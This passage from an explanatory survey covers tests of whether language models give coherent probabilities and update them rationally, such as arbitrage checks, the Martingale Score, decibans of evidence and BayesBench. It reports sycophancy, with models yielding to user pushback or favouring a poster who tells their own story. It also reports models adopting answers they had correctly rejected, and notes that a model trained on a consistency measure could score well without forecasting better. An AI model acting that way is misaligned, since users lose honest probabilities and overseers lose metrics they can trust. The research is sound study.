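| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the special training | +4.0% | −100% |

Negative numbers are improvements. Two methods removed every violation, but one gained little accuracy and the other lost some. When Yuan and colleagues trained their model without the written reasoning, its improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Inconsistencies therefore seem most useful for showing where to look, since one answer may draw on evidence missing from another. Plain averaging achieved about two thirds of the gain in accuracy, so part of the benefit may come simply from making several attempts.

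Training a model to forecast accurately can also make its forecasts somewhat more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model on the outcomes of past events, with no reward for consistency. On Paleka and colleagues' tests, the model's arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall, though it got worse at making its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1.

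### Coherent and wrong

Andrews and Sarkar separate coherence from accuracy with the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow. The forecaster is perfectly coherent, because one possible outcome, however absurd, fits all the forecasts, so a bettor can't make a Dutch book against them. Someone who follows the evidence carefully but does the arithmetic badly would score worse on Andrews and Sarkar's measure.

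At the other extreme, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, including those that compare a question with its rewording or its opposite. The same forecaster would fail a check on three mutually exclusive outcomes. A varied set of rules therefore makes it harder to pass by always answering 50%, but no set of rules can exclude the dogmatist.

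Training can produce both kinds of empty coherence. Dragonevskiy trained a small model with a penalty equal to the profit that a bettor could make from its answers. Its typical violation on opposites fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of four runs, its accuracy on simple chains of comparison (A is taller than B, B is taller than C) fell to chance. Some answers had moved to 50%, while others had become extreme and consistent with each other without being true. Adding a penalty for errors on known facts prevented this drop in accuracy in eight of ten further runs.

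The same problem can affect measurements of models that nobody has trained this way. Dragonevskiy found almost no incoherence in an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters when each question kept the same format. But the model was also close to certain in nearly all its answers, and near-certain answers satisfy several of the rules almost automatically. It therefore helps to report a model's confidence alongside its arbitrage profit.

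Supporters accept most of this. Fluri and colleagues warn against trusting a model because it passes, and Andrews notes that a coherent model's beliefs could still be terrible. Supporters claim that a violation proves an error, which remains true however many dogmatic models pass. The correlation between consistency and accuracy is less secure, because it comes mostly from models that developers had not trained to be consistent. Paleka and colleagues expect that a model trained on their measure could learn to score well without forecasting any better.

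### The effect of wording

Irrelevant remarks can make a model appear less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the user to their stock questions and repeated the test with GPT-OSS-120B. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" raised the average profit. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came when the user expressed optimism or mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Giving the model relevant information, in this case the company's name and a current headline, also raised profits.

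How researchers extract a model's probabilities also affects how well they fit together. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and the open language model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. They asked each model for the probability that a given label was correct and, separately, the probability that it was not. The two should add up to 100%. Jev's totals were off by 6 percentage points on average. Qwen's were off by 29 points when the researchers read the probabilities from its next-token probabilities, and by 12 when it wrote them out.

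Qwen's errors also went in opposite directions under the two methods. Measured by next-token probabilities, it rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When it wrote its probabilities out, it more often accepted both. A checker who used only one method would have attributed the bias to the model, when it came partly from the method.

Jev's probabilities also changed by 6 points on average when "not the first label" was reworded as "either the second or the third", which means the same thing. This change is about as large as Jev's error on negation. Li and colleagues concede that some of what they measured may be sensitivity to wording and have little to do with logic.

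Andrews replies that such violations should count. If two users ask the same thing in different words and receive different probabilities, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the cause. But the cause matters for fixing the problem, and Dragonevskiy suggests one. A model might be trained on equal amounts of text from writers who assert a claim and writers who deny it. If 70% of the formal text comes from the first group and 70% of the informal text from the second, a model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 70% after a formal question and 30% after an informal one. More text of the same kind would not help, because style does predict what these writers believe, even though a user's style is no evidence about whether the claim is true.

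The choice of questions also affects the result. A model that looks coherent on 14 events may be incoherent on 30, so an arbitrage profit is hard to interpret without the list of events used, and comparisons between models need a common list. Checkers can't ask about everything. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no events have over a million possible combinations of outcomes, and Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on large sets of questions.

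### When the model sees the connection

A model that has just estimated a 70% chance that a drug will be approved can answer a question about non-approval by subtracting from 100, without reassessing the drug. The two answers will add up to 100% even if the 70% was a guess.

In two studies, models gave more consistent answers when they saw related questions together. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about future events, such as whether a film would reach a certain rating. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the cases. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 stock questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, the arbitrage profit fell to about the level that rounding would produce.

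Checkers can respond by asking each question in a new conversation, but a capable model might still generate the related questions unprompted. Fluri and colleagues tested an early version of this by instructing GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. The share of large errors fell from 11% to 3% on opposites but rose from 12.5% to 17% on rewordings, and it didn't improve on Bayes' rule. A checker can therefore switch to relations that the model hasn't checked, and Paleka and colleagues suggest using a second AI system to find them.

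Matched answers are still an improvement for users, since someone who makes several decisions about the same drug needs probabilities that agree. For this reason, Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems carry an explicit record of their beliefs from one conversation to the next. But a checker then learns less from the agreement. When two separate estimates agree, that is some evidence that both are reasonable. If one was calculated from the other, their agreement shows only that the arithmetic is correct.

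### Who supplies the logic

Every consistency check depends on a correct description of how the questions are related. This was easy in the stock experiments, because the researchers built the events from four ranges of returns. It is harder with ordinary questions. An assistant might give 70% to "the FDA approves the drug by December" and 20% to "the FDA rejects the drug by December". These add up to 90%, which is consistent because the agency may not have decided by then. A checker who assumed that one or the other must happen would wrongly report an inconsistency.

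Researchers often leave this work to language models, so the check relies on a model's judgement, although its appeal was that it needed so little judgement. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write the related questions, then used a second request to a model to discard groups with faulty logic. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 generate theirs. They list two limitations of their method: someone must supply the relations, and it can handle only three kinds.

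Still, deciding whether one event implies another usually takes less knowledge than estimating the probability of either, and anyone can inspect the questions afterwards. For example, a reader with no medical training can spot the mistake about December.

A harder limit is that most relations that matter to a forecast aren't logical. A failed third trial should make approval less likely, but the rules of probability don't determine how much less likely. An assistant that gives a 70% chance of approval if the trial succeeds, 70% if it fails and 70% overall is coherent, and a bettor couldn't make a sure profit from its answers.

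## Checking whether changes of belief are predictable

If the drug assistant expects to put the probability of approval at 80% next week whatever the third trial shows, it should put it at 80% today. If it stays at 70% until then, a bettor can buy the approval contract from it now for 0.70 and sell it back next week for 0.80. A consistency check on either day could miss this problem, because the assistant's probabilities may be coherent on both days.

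### Why the expected change is zero

A rational reasoner can expect to change its mind, but it can't expect the change to go one way on average. Take the earlier figures, in which the third trial fails for 20% of drugs that go on to approval and 60% of those that do not. An assistant at 70% should give the failure a probability of

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32

A failure would lower the assistant's belief by 26.25 points, to 43.75%. A success, which has a probability of 0.68, would raise it by about 12.35 points. The fall and the rise each come to about 8.4 points when multiplied by their probabilities, so they cancel. The assistant can still predict that its belief will probably rise, since success is about twice as likely as failure, but the fall has to be about twice as large as the rise.

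The same holds for any evidence. Let A be 1 if the FDA approves the drug and 0 if it doesn't. The prior is the expected value of A given what the reasoner knows now, and the posterior is its expected value once the evidence is in. By the law of total expectation, averaging the posterior over all the evidence that might arrive gives back the prior:

E[ E(A | evidence) ] = E(A)

so

E[ posterior − prior | prior ] = 0

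This rule is known as the martingale property because mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. A checker needs only the beliefs themselves to test it, which makes the test attractive for questions with no agreed answer.

### The Martingale Score

A single change of belief can't break a rule about averages, so a test needs many questions. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, record a model's prior and posterior on each question and fit a straight line to the results:

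change = β₀ + β₁ × prior + error

The score M is the estimated slope:

M = Σ(changeᵢ − mean change)(priorᵢ − mean prior) ÷ Σ(priorᵢ − mean prior)²

If the expected change is zero at every prior, changes and priors have no covariance and the true slope is zero.

Suppose a model answers four questions:

| Prior | Posterior | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
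| 0.8 | 0.84 | +0.04 |

The mean change is 0 and the mean prior is 0.5. The score is 0.028 divided by 0.2, or 0.14. Every belief moved further in the direction it already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise.

He and colleagues tested six models that are now old, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast events from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket, considered contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They received no special instructions, instructions to question their own views, or instructions to argue only for what they already believed. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself.

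Step-by-step reasoning gave positive scores in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. The scores averaged 0.037 for forecasting and about 0.10 for contested opinions. Each score is the slope for a single step of reasoning, and the effect can compound over several steps. If the slope stays the same, a belief that starts 20 points above the model's average will on average be 24 points above it after five steps with a slope of 0.037, and 32 points above it with a slope of 0.10.

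The three negative scores all came from paper review, when models were told to argue only for their existing belief. This is odd, because one would expect the most entrenchment there. He and colleagues report an average of 0.086 for paper review, which is the average of the 18 scores if the minus signs are ignored. With the signs, the average is 0.057.

Telling a model to question its views made almost no difference overall. Debate helped with forecasting, where 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. DeepSeek R1, the only model in the group trained to reason at length, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others.

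To find out whether entrenchment is related to accuracy, He and colleagues compared the size of each Martingale Score with the Brier score. In forecasting, combinations with larger Martingale Scores were less accurate. When the Martingale Score was near zero, step-by-step forecasts did slightly better than the Brier score of 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%, and when it was about 0.04, they did worse. The study did not establish such a link in paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable. Despite this entrenchment, beliefs moved slightly closer to the truth on average across the experiments.

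### What a score of zero can hide

A model that never changes its beliefs passes with a score of zero, because its changes are all zero and so don't vary with its priors. An assistant that reads about the failed trial and stays at 70% would therefore score better on this measure than one that responds sensibly but stays a little too close to its first opinion.

The slope also misses a drift that affects all beliefs equally. If every probability rises by 5 points during reasoning, the changes are completely predictable, but the line through them is flat. The 5 points appear in β₀, which the score leaves out.

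Other tests of the martingale property have different gaps. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares how much a belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. For a rational reasoner, movement must equal the reduction in uncertainty on average.

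For example, someone about to toss two fair coins believes there is a 25% chance of two heads, so their initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the belief rises to 50% and then moves to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the belief drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. These two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

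More movement than this suggests that someone keeps changing their mind without learning much. Augenblick and Rabin found this in more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified, which is the opposite error to that of He and colleagues' models.

But an assistant that ignores evidence can also pass this test. Suppose it stays at 70% until the FDA announces its decision, then jumps to 100% or 0%. If the FDA approves 70% of such drugs, the expected movement is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which equals the initial uncertainty. Checking whether an assistant responds enough to a particular piece of evidence requires a separate estimate of how much that evidence should change its belief.

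### When the first guess is wrong

He and colleagues call the martingale property the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, citing Molavi (2021), *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*. Molavi's argument is less favourable to the test than this suggests. The expected change in belief is zero according to the reasoner's own probabilities, but it is zero in the data only if those probabilities are right about what evidence will turn up.

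Suppose a model gives 70% to events that happen 90% of the time and 30% to events that happen 10% of the time. It then reasons well, and its beliefs move on average to 80% and 20%. The score is 0.5, far above anything in He and colleagues' results, though the model may have applied Bayes' rule correctly at every step. Its only error was that its first guesses were too close to 50%. First guesses that were too far from 50% would have the opposite effect on the score, because good evidence would move the beliefs back towards 50%.

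*Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) shows that when a question has a limited number of possible answers and the prior rules none of them out, almost any pattern of posteriors is compatible with Bayesian updating by someone who misunderstands how the evidence arises.

If the measurements are sound, a nonzero slope therefore reveals a fault in the model's beliefs, but the fault may lie in the initial belief rather than in the updating. The difference may not matter much to someone who relies on the answers, but it matters to a developer, who would treat overly cautious first guesses differently from reasoning that favors the initial belief. The forecasting results are some evidence against overly cautious guesses as the main explanation. Reasoning that corrects such guesses should make forecasts more accurate, but the combinations with larger scores were less accurate.

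### Errors in reading the beliefs

In He and colleagues' study, an LLM judge (GPT-4o) read the models' reasoning and estimated the probability at each step, which the models didn't state themselves. The judge's estimates correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.72 and 0.88 with those of two people, who each read at most 20 problems.

Random errors in these readings push the score down. Suppose the judge reads a prior 5 points too high by chance, then reads the posterior correctly. The measured change will be 5 points too low. Priors that look high will therefore tend to fall, and priors that look low will tend to rise. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that a perfectly rational reasoner would have an expected score of

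M = −(noise variance) ÷ (variance of true priors + noise variance)

If true priors have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the score is −0.0025/0.0425, or about −0.06. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the problem while searching the researchers' work for bugs, but its proposed correction was incomplete.

Akke and colleagues' own correction estimates the slope using the belief from the previous step instead of the current one, because the noise in that earlier reading isn't part of the measured change. They tested it on a simulated rational agent with noise added to its beliefs. The score was −0.035 without the correction, which would have looked like a real fault, and 0.002 with it.

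Independent noise therefore can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores. The scores are surprisingly high given how much the judges disagreed. If two judges make independent errors of equal size, a correlation of 0.75 means that a quarter of the variance in each judge's readings is noise. If the errors were also independent from one step to the next, a rational model would score about −0.25. Either the true entrenchment was much stronger than reported or, more plausibly, most of a judge's errors carry over from one step to the next and cancel when the change in belief is calculated.

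Systematic errors by the judge could produce positive scores. The judge received the whole argument at once and was told to give its own belief after each step, as an independent observer. It had to rate the early steps as if it hadn't seen the conclusion, which is hard. Suppose its reading of each prior is shifted by a fifth of the change that follows. If true priors vary by 20 points and true changes vary by 10, a perfectly rational model would score about 0.04, roughly the average that He and colleagues found for forecasting. The judge might also mistake a longer argument for a more confident one. If it reads each later belief as 10% further from the midpoint than it really is, that alone adds 0.10 to the score.

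He and colleagues think judge bias is highly unlikely to explain their results, because the judges agreed with one another. But all the judges, including the human ones, did the same task, so they could share a bias. The debate results are better evidence for their view. The same method gave mostly negative scores for debates about forecasts, so any bias doesn't raise every score. Showing the judge each step without the later ones would remove the risk of leakage.

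### Models that learn from their own output

Researchers can avoid needing a judge by using a model's own predictions. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) takes this approach to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

They give the case of a drug trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have results so far. A company asks a model to predict the 51st patient's result. Alternatively, the model could first invent results for several other patients, add them to the data and then make the same prediction. The invented results contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't alter the prediction:

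P(next result | data) = P(result k places later | data)

This is the martingale property again, applied to evidence the model generates itself. It holds for any Bayesian reasoner that treats the order of the patients as irrelevant. Falck and colleagues call a violation an "introspective hallucination", because the model changes its prediction based only on evidence it generated.

The researchers tested models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 on simple data whose true pattern they knew, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian statistical model. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more common when they generated 100. Most models also failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a small set of invented patients with symptoms and diagnoses.

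Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They also acknowledge that small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of departing from the pattern at each flip has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 flips. Failure on a long sequence may therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles a short one.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same question repeatedly in one sequence, each with its earlier answers included in the context. At each step they recorded the exact probability the model gave each possible answer. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. The drift was much smaller when the prompt already contained a few answers that the model had given separately.

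This suggests that some of the violations are temporary, at least on such questions. But a model can settle on worse beliefs than it started with. On a test of common sense, Llama answered 78% of questions correctly when asked once in the usual way. When it was asked repeatedly, its answers favoured the right option only 50% of the time without the separately generated answers in the prompt, and 78% of the time with five of them. Kim and colleagues also trained the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones, which greatly reduced the drift. They caution that a model can satisfy the martingale property and still be badly calibrated, and that a stable average is only part of what the property requires.

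### Reasoning models from 2026

Akke and colleagues tested five models trained to reason at length, a type that He and colleagues did not systematically study. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. They ran simulated searches for the best protein, catalyst or set of reaction conditions, and in each round they proposed a few experiments and received the results. A judge read the reasoning and estimated the probability the model assigned to each option, such as a particular solvent, being part of the best combination.

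After the researchers corrected for noise, the slopes were negative for every model. Beliefs moved roughly three times as much after the first results as in later rounds, and the models gave new data more influence than a rational reasoner would. This happened even when the researchers replaced the chemistry with meaningless labels such as the names of cars and birds. They got the same result when they inferred beliefs from the chosen experiments instead of using the judge's readings.

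The two studies are compatible because He and colleagues had models generate their own arguments about a fixed question, while Akke and colleagues gave theirs new, noisy data in every round. Since the models, the tasks and the correction all differ, the comparison can't show that newer models have stopped entrenching their beliefs. The negative slopes could also have more than one cause. Akke and colleagues found that the measured beliefs were clearly overconfident, but couldn't tell whether this came from the models or the judge. If the models' first beliefs were overconfident, sound updating would also have produced negative slopes by making those beliefs less extreme.

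Newer models have had mixed results on tests with known answers. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested whether models try to disprove their own hypotheses or only look for confirmation, and found less confirmation bias in recent models that write longer reasoning traces. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) looked at cases where Qwen3-8B's answer partway through its reasoning differed from its final one. When asked to choose between the two answers, the model picked the final one at least 95% of the time on each of two question sets. When only the earlier answer was right, the model picked it 0% of the time on one set and 7% on the other.

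*DERELAB* (2026) gives models a conclusion, then new information that conflicts with it. Confirmation bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. On one kind of update, GPT-5-mini recognised in 95% of cases that the new information weakened the conclusion, but gave the correct revised answer in only 20%. A martingale test could miss this failure, because a model that recognises contrary evidence but keeps its answer has no change of belief to predict.

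## Checking whether evidence gets its proper weight

A model that recognises contrary evidence but keeps its answer has given that evidence no weight. To measure the mistake, a checker has to know how much weight the evidence deserved. On most real questions only an expert or another model can estimate this, and either may be wrong.

Controlling the evidence can avoid this problem. The experimenter chooses a claim that someone has already tested, withholds the result and shows the model other findings one at a time. The experimenter then knows exactly what the model saw and can compare the model's beliefs with the withheld result, without needing a judge to assess its reasoning.

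Over thousands of such cases, a checker can test whether large changes of belief predict the results as well as they should.

### Measuring weight

Percentage points are a poor guide to the strength of evidence. Going from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds by 1.04, while going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them. Weight of evidence is therefore the change in the logarithm of the odds:

weight = 10 × log₁₀(new odds ÷ old odds)

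The unit for the weight of evidence is the deciban, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good introduced for evidence that arrives piece by piece. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and three roughly double them.

For a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the new odds divided by the old odds equal the likelihood ratio. The failed drug trial, with a ratio of one third, has a weight of −4.8 decibans whether the assistant starts at 70% or at 20%. Two such failures would have a combined weight of −9.5 decibans if they were independent.

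### Biological hypotheses with a withheld result

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to EDB-Bio, a set of 96,000 biological hypotheses. Each hypothesis concerns whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells, whether cancer cells need a gene to grow, or whether a genetic variant influences a trait. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that the withheld measurement supports the hypothesis.

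One hypothesis was that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells. Two of the seven related results involved the same drug in other cells, and the gene became more active in both. The other five showed no clear effect. Ibis0, a model the researchers trained for the task, gave the hypothesis a 20% chance of being true. In the withheld measurement, the drug had raised the gene's activity.

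Always answering 50% would earn a Brier score of 0.25. Two leading models from mid-2026 did worse, Claude Opus 5 at 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.288. Their probabilities were too low overall, but each model would still rate a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three quarters of the time.

The design of the test may explain part of this. In the source data, about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and the cells need the gene in about 10% of the tested pairs of gene and cell line. A model whose probabilities reflect these rates will look too pessimistic on EDB-Bio, where half of the hypotheses are supported. Telling the models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more realistic but worsened their ranking of the hypotheses.

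### Whether the updates are the right size

Igoe and colleagues therefore also use a measure that does not depend on the starting belief. They group a model's updates by size, then compare the hypotheses in each group with others for which the model started from a similar belief and hardly changed it.

Suppose the updates in one group average 10 decibans, so the model multiplied its odds by ten. If the odds that these hypotheses are supported are also ten times those in the comparison group, the updates were the right size. If they are only 2.6 times as high, which is 4.1 decibans, the results justify 41% of the movement. The slope β summarises this ratio across the groups, counting the groups with larger updates more heavily:

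β = change in log-odds that the results justify ÷ change in log-odds that the model made

A value of 1 means the updates are the right size on average. The model overreacts if the value is below 1 and underreacts if it is above 1.

If a model moves from 30% to 50% after reading a new result, its odds rise from 3:7 to 1:1, a weight of 3.7 decibans. If the model's β is 0.41, the justified weight is 0.41 × 3.7 = 1.5 decibans, which multiplies the odds by 1.4. The model should have moved only to about 38%.

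Every model had a β below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3-30B when it answered without reasoning first, so its updates were about eight times too large. The highest was 0.89, for a version of Ibis0 that the researchers trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding good Brier scores. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell in between.

The 0.41 comes from another version of Ibis0, a classifier that outputs a probability directly instead of writing it as text. This classifier was the best forecaster in the study, with a Brier score of 0.177, even though its updates were more than twice as large as they should have been. Its results on genetic variants suggest how both can be true. Before it received any evidence, it gave the right answer an average probability of 73%, and all 16 results together added only 5 percentage points. A good starting probability improves the Brier score,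 so a forecaster can score well while using evidence poorly.

The size of the overreaction is less certain for models that write their answers. A written probability varies from one attempt to the next, and the researchers used a single attempt at each step. Some apparent updates are therefore random variation rather than responses to evidence, which pulls β towards zero. The classifier gives the same answer every time, so its 0.41 is the most reliable evidence of overreaction. The 0.89 does not reflect any failures to update, because the calculation leaves out cases in which the probability did not change. These were 68% of the total for that version of Ibis0.

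Updating beliefs by the right amount could help scientists decide which experiment to run next. Igoe and colleagues used Ibis0 to calculate which hidden result would reduce its uncertainty most if revealed. The first experiment chosen this way yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the one Claude Opus 5 chose when asked directly. But they also used Ibis0 to measure the information, which favours the method built on it. Belief approached the right answer only slightly faster with this method than with Claude's choices.

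### Order and combination

The same evidence, presented in any order, should lead to the same belief. To test this, Igoe and colleagues placed one strong supporting result among nine neutral ones, in first, fourth, seventh or tenth position, and compared the model's final beliefs.

They also tested how models combine conflicting results. They took a supporting result, made a copy with the direction of the effect reversed, and showed the model each one alone and then both together. The weight the model gives the pair should equal the sum of the weights it gives each result alone.

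| Model | Brier score | Extra weight when the strong result comes first (decibans) | Error in combining a conflicting pair (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | +1.01 | 4.16 |
| Ibis0, written answer without reasoning | 0.193 | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 0.334 | +0.69 | 7.54 |

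The best forecaster was again among the least consistent. Its order effect was 1 deciban, enough to raise a belief from 50% to about 56%. GPT-5.6 Sol forecast worse than someone who always answers 50%, but was the most consistent model on both tests. Letting Qwen and Ibis0 reason in writing reduced the advantage of coming first by about half a deciban for each.

The order test is the stricter of the two, because changing the order adds no information. Adding weights assumes that the results are independent, which is doubtful when two experiments have identical details and opposite results. A scientist who saw such a pair might reasonably doubt the method behind both, so some of the error in combining them may be sensible caution.

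### When Bayes' rule supplies the answer

In some tasks the experimenter can calculate the correct belief at every step, so a checker can assess each update without waiting for a result. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, had seven open models watch a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is

(1 + heads so far) ÷ (2 + flips so far)

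After three heads in four flips, this gives 4/6, or 67%. Over 100 flips, the models usually moved in the right direction. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

The wording of the question may explain some of the overshooting. Samanta and colleagues asked the models to predict the next flip and took the probability of the answer "heads" as the model's estimate. If a model has learned that a coin lands heads 75% of the time, it will be right most often by always answering "heads". Its estimate would then be measured as 100% instead of 75%.

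Another task tests separately whether a model learns from evidence and whether it uses what it has learned. The models saw 50 film ratings by one user and had to identify which of four types of user had given them, then predict that user's rating of another film. The researchers measured how much probability would have to move for a model's answer to match the Bayesian one. The largest Llama model was closer to the Bayesian answer than the smallest on the type of user (45% against 61%), but further from it on the predicted rating (53% against 28%). Neither model could be expected to match the Bayesian answer exactly, because the models saw only each type's average rating for a film, while the calculation used the full range of ratings.

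These models have between 3 and 70 billion parameters and come from older families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Newer models do much better when they have the right tools. The harder version of ProteinWorld, the artificial task mentioned earlier, has no simple formula for the answer. Filbry and colleagues found that recent reasoning models could still approximate the answer closely by writing and running code, and that they stayed consistent over more than ten observations on problems with an exact solution. When someone specifies how probable each observation is under each hypothesis, the calculation is becoming a minor obstacle.

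### When the model supplies its own likelihoods

A checker who does not know the right likelihoods can still test whether a model's updates are consistent with the likelihoods it assigns. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) gave models the start of a conversation about literature and measured the probabilities they assigned to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as endings to "My favourite author is". In separate runs, they measured the probability each model assigned to the statement "I prefer reading social observers" when it came from a fan of each author, and how the odds between the authors changed after the speaker made that statement.

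By Bayes' rule, the change in the log-odds should equal the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two over many such comparisons:

coefficient = correlation(log likelihood ratio, change in log-odds)

It rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with 15 billion parameters. All the models were base models, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions, so the trend may not extend to current assistants.

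A correlation does not show whether the updates are large enough, because a model that always moved half as far as its likelihoods implied would still have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope, which was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the models they list. If a statement had a weight of 10 decibans according to the Qwen model's own likelihoods, the model's belief would typically move by about 5.

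A slope below 1 here means that the model moved too little, whereas a β below 1 in EDB-Bio means that it moved too much. Both can be true of a model whose likelihoods are far too extreme, because it can move less than they imply and still move more than the results justify. Measurement error could also flatten the slope in Imran and colleagues' test, because the probability of a statement depends partly on its exact wording. They suspect that their choice of statements contributed, since the statements were much less probable than the authors' names.

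*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coefficient to games in which players have incomplete information. In the early rounds, models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated beliefs did. The agreement weakened as the games went on, which a test with a single update would not detect.

### Who supplied the evidence

A claim from a reliable source deserves more weight than the same claim from an unreliable one, so a model should take the source into account. It should also keep the source separate from its own prior opinion. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested this by measuring the probabilities that models gave to possible answers, then telling them that a tool, a document or a user had proposed one of those answers. Their results fit a simple law:

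log(final odds) = k × log(initial odds) + pull of the evidence

A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule has k = 1. On arithmetic problems, k was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models measured, so the models gave too little weight to their earlier beliefs.

Suppose a model is working out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a faulty calculator reports 137. The model initially favours 127 over 137 by 20 to 1, and the calculator's report should multiply the odds on 137 by ten. By Bayes' rule, the model should still favour 127 by 2 to 1. With a k of 0.4, its initial odds count as only 3.3 to 1, so it ends up favouring 137 by about 3 to 1.

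Discounting is not always a mistake, because a k below 1 partly corrects a model's initial probabilities when they are overconfident. Models also discounted a number more when it came from a user than when the same number came from a tool.

Models' use of a proposed answer is harder to defend when they can tell that it is wrong. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check a proposed answer and, in separate trials, to solve the problem with that answer in view. On logic puzzles, the models adopted between 93% and 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected when checking. On some science questions, the figure reached 99.4%. Testing only whether a model can recognise bad evidence will therefore miss cases in which it uses that evidence anyway.

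*Hearsay or Fact?* isolates the effect of wording by introducing the same sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Across 15 combinations of model and software, the models' probabilities moved in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of the 15, they moved 2 to 9 points less when the sentence was presented as hearsay.

It is reasonable to give an anonymous source somewhat less weight. But in at least seven of the combinations, hearsay also made the models more likely to move in the wrong direction, which is hard to justify unless one expects anonymous speakers to mislead. The sentences' labels give only a direction, so the study doesn't cover how far the models should have moved.

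Talking with an interested party can also change how a model treats the facts. In another part of BayesBench, models judged who was at fault in 100 disputes from the Reddit forum AmItheAsshole. They gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when a simulated poster told them the story in conversation than when they read the same facts as plain text. In the larger models, this bias shrank as more facts arrived but did not disappear.

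### Disagreement without evidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users to please them. Suppose the drug assistant gives a 70% chance of approval and the user replies, "I don't think that's right." An assistant that drops to 44% has probably given way to pressure. If the user had instead replied that a third trial had failed, the same drop would be correct. A test that counts only how often a model changes its answer can't distinguish these two cases.

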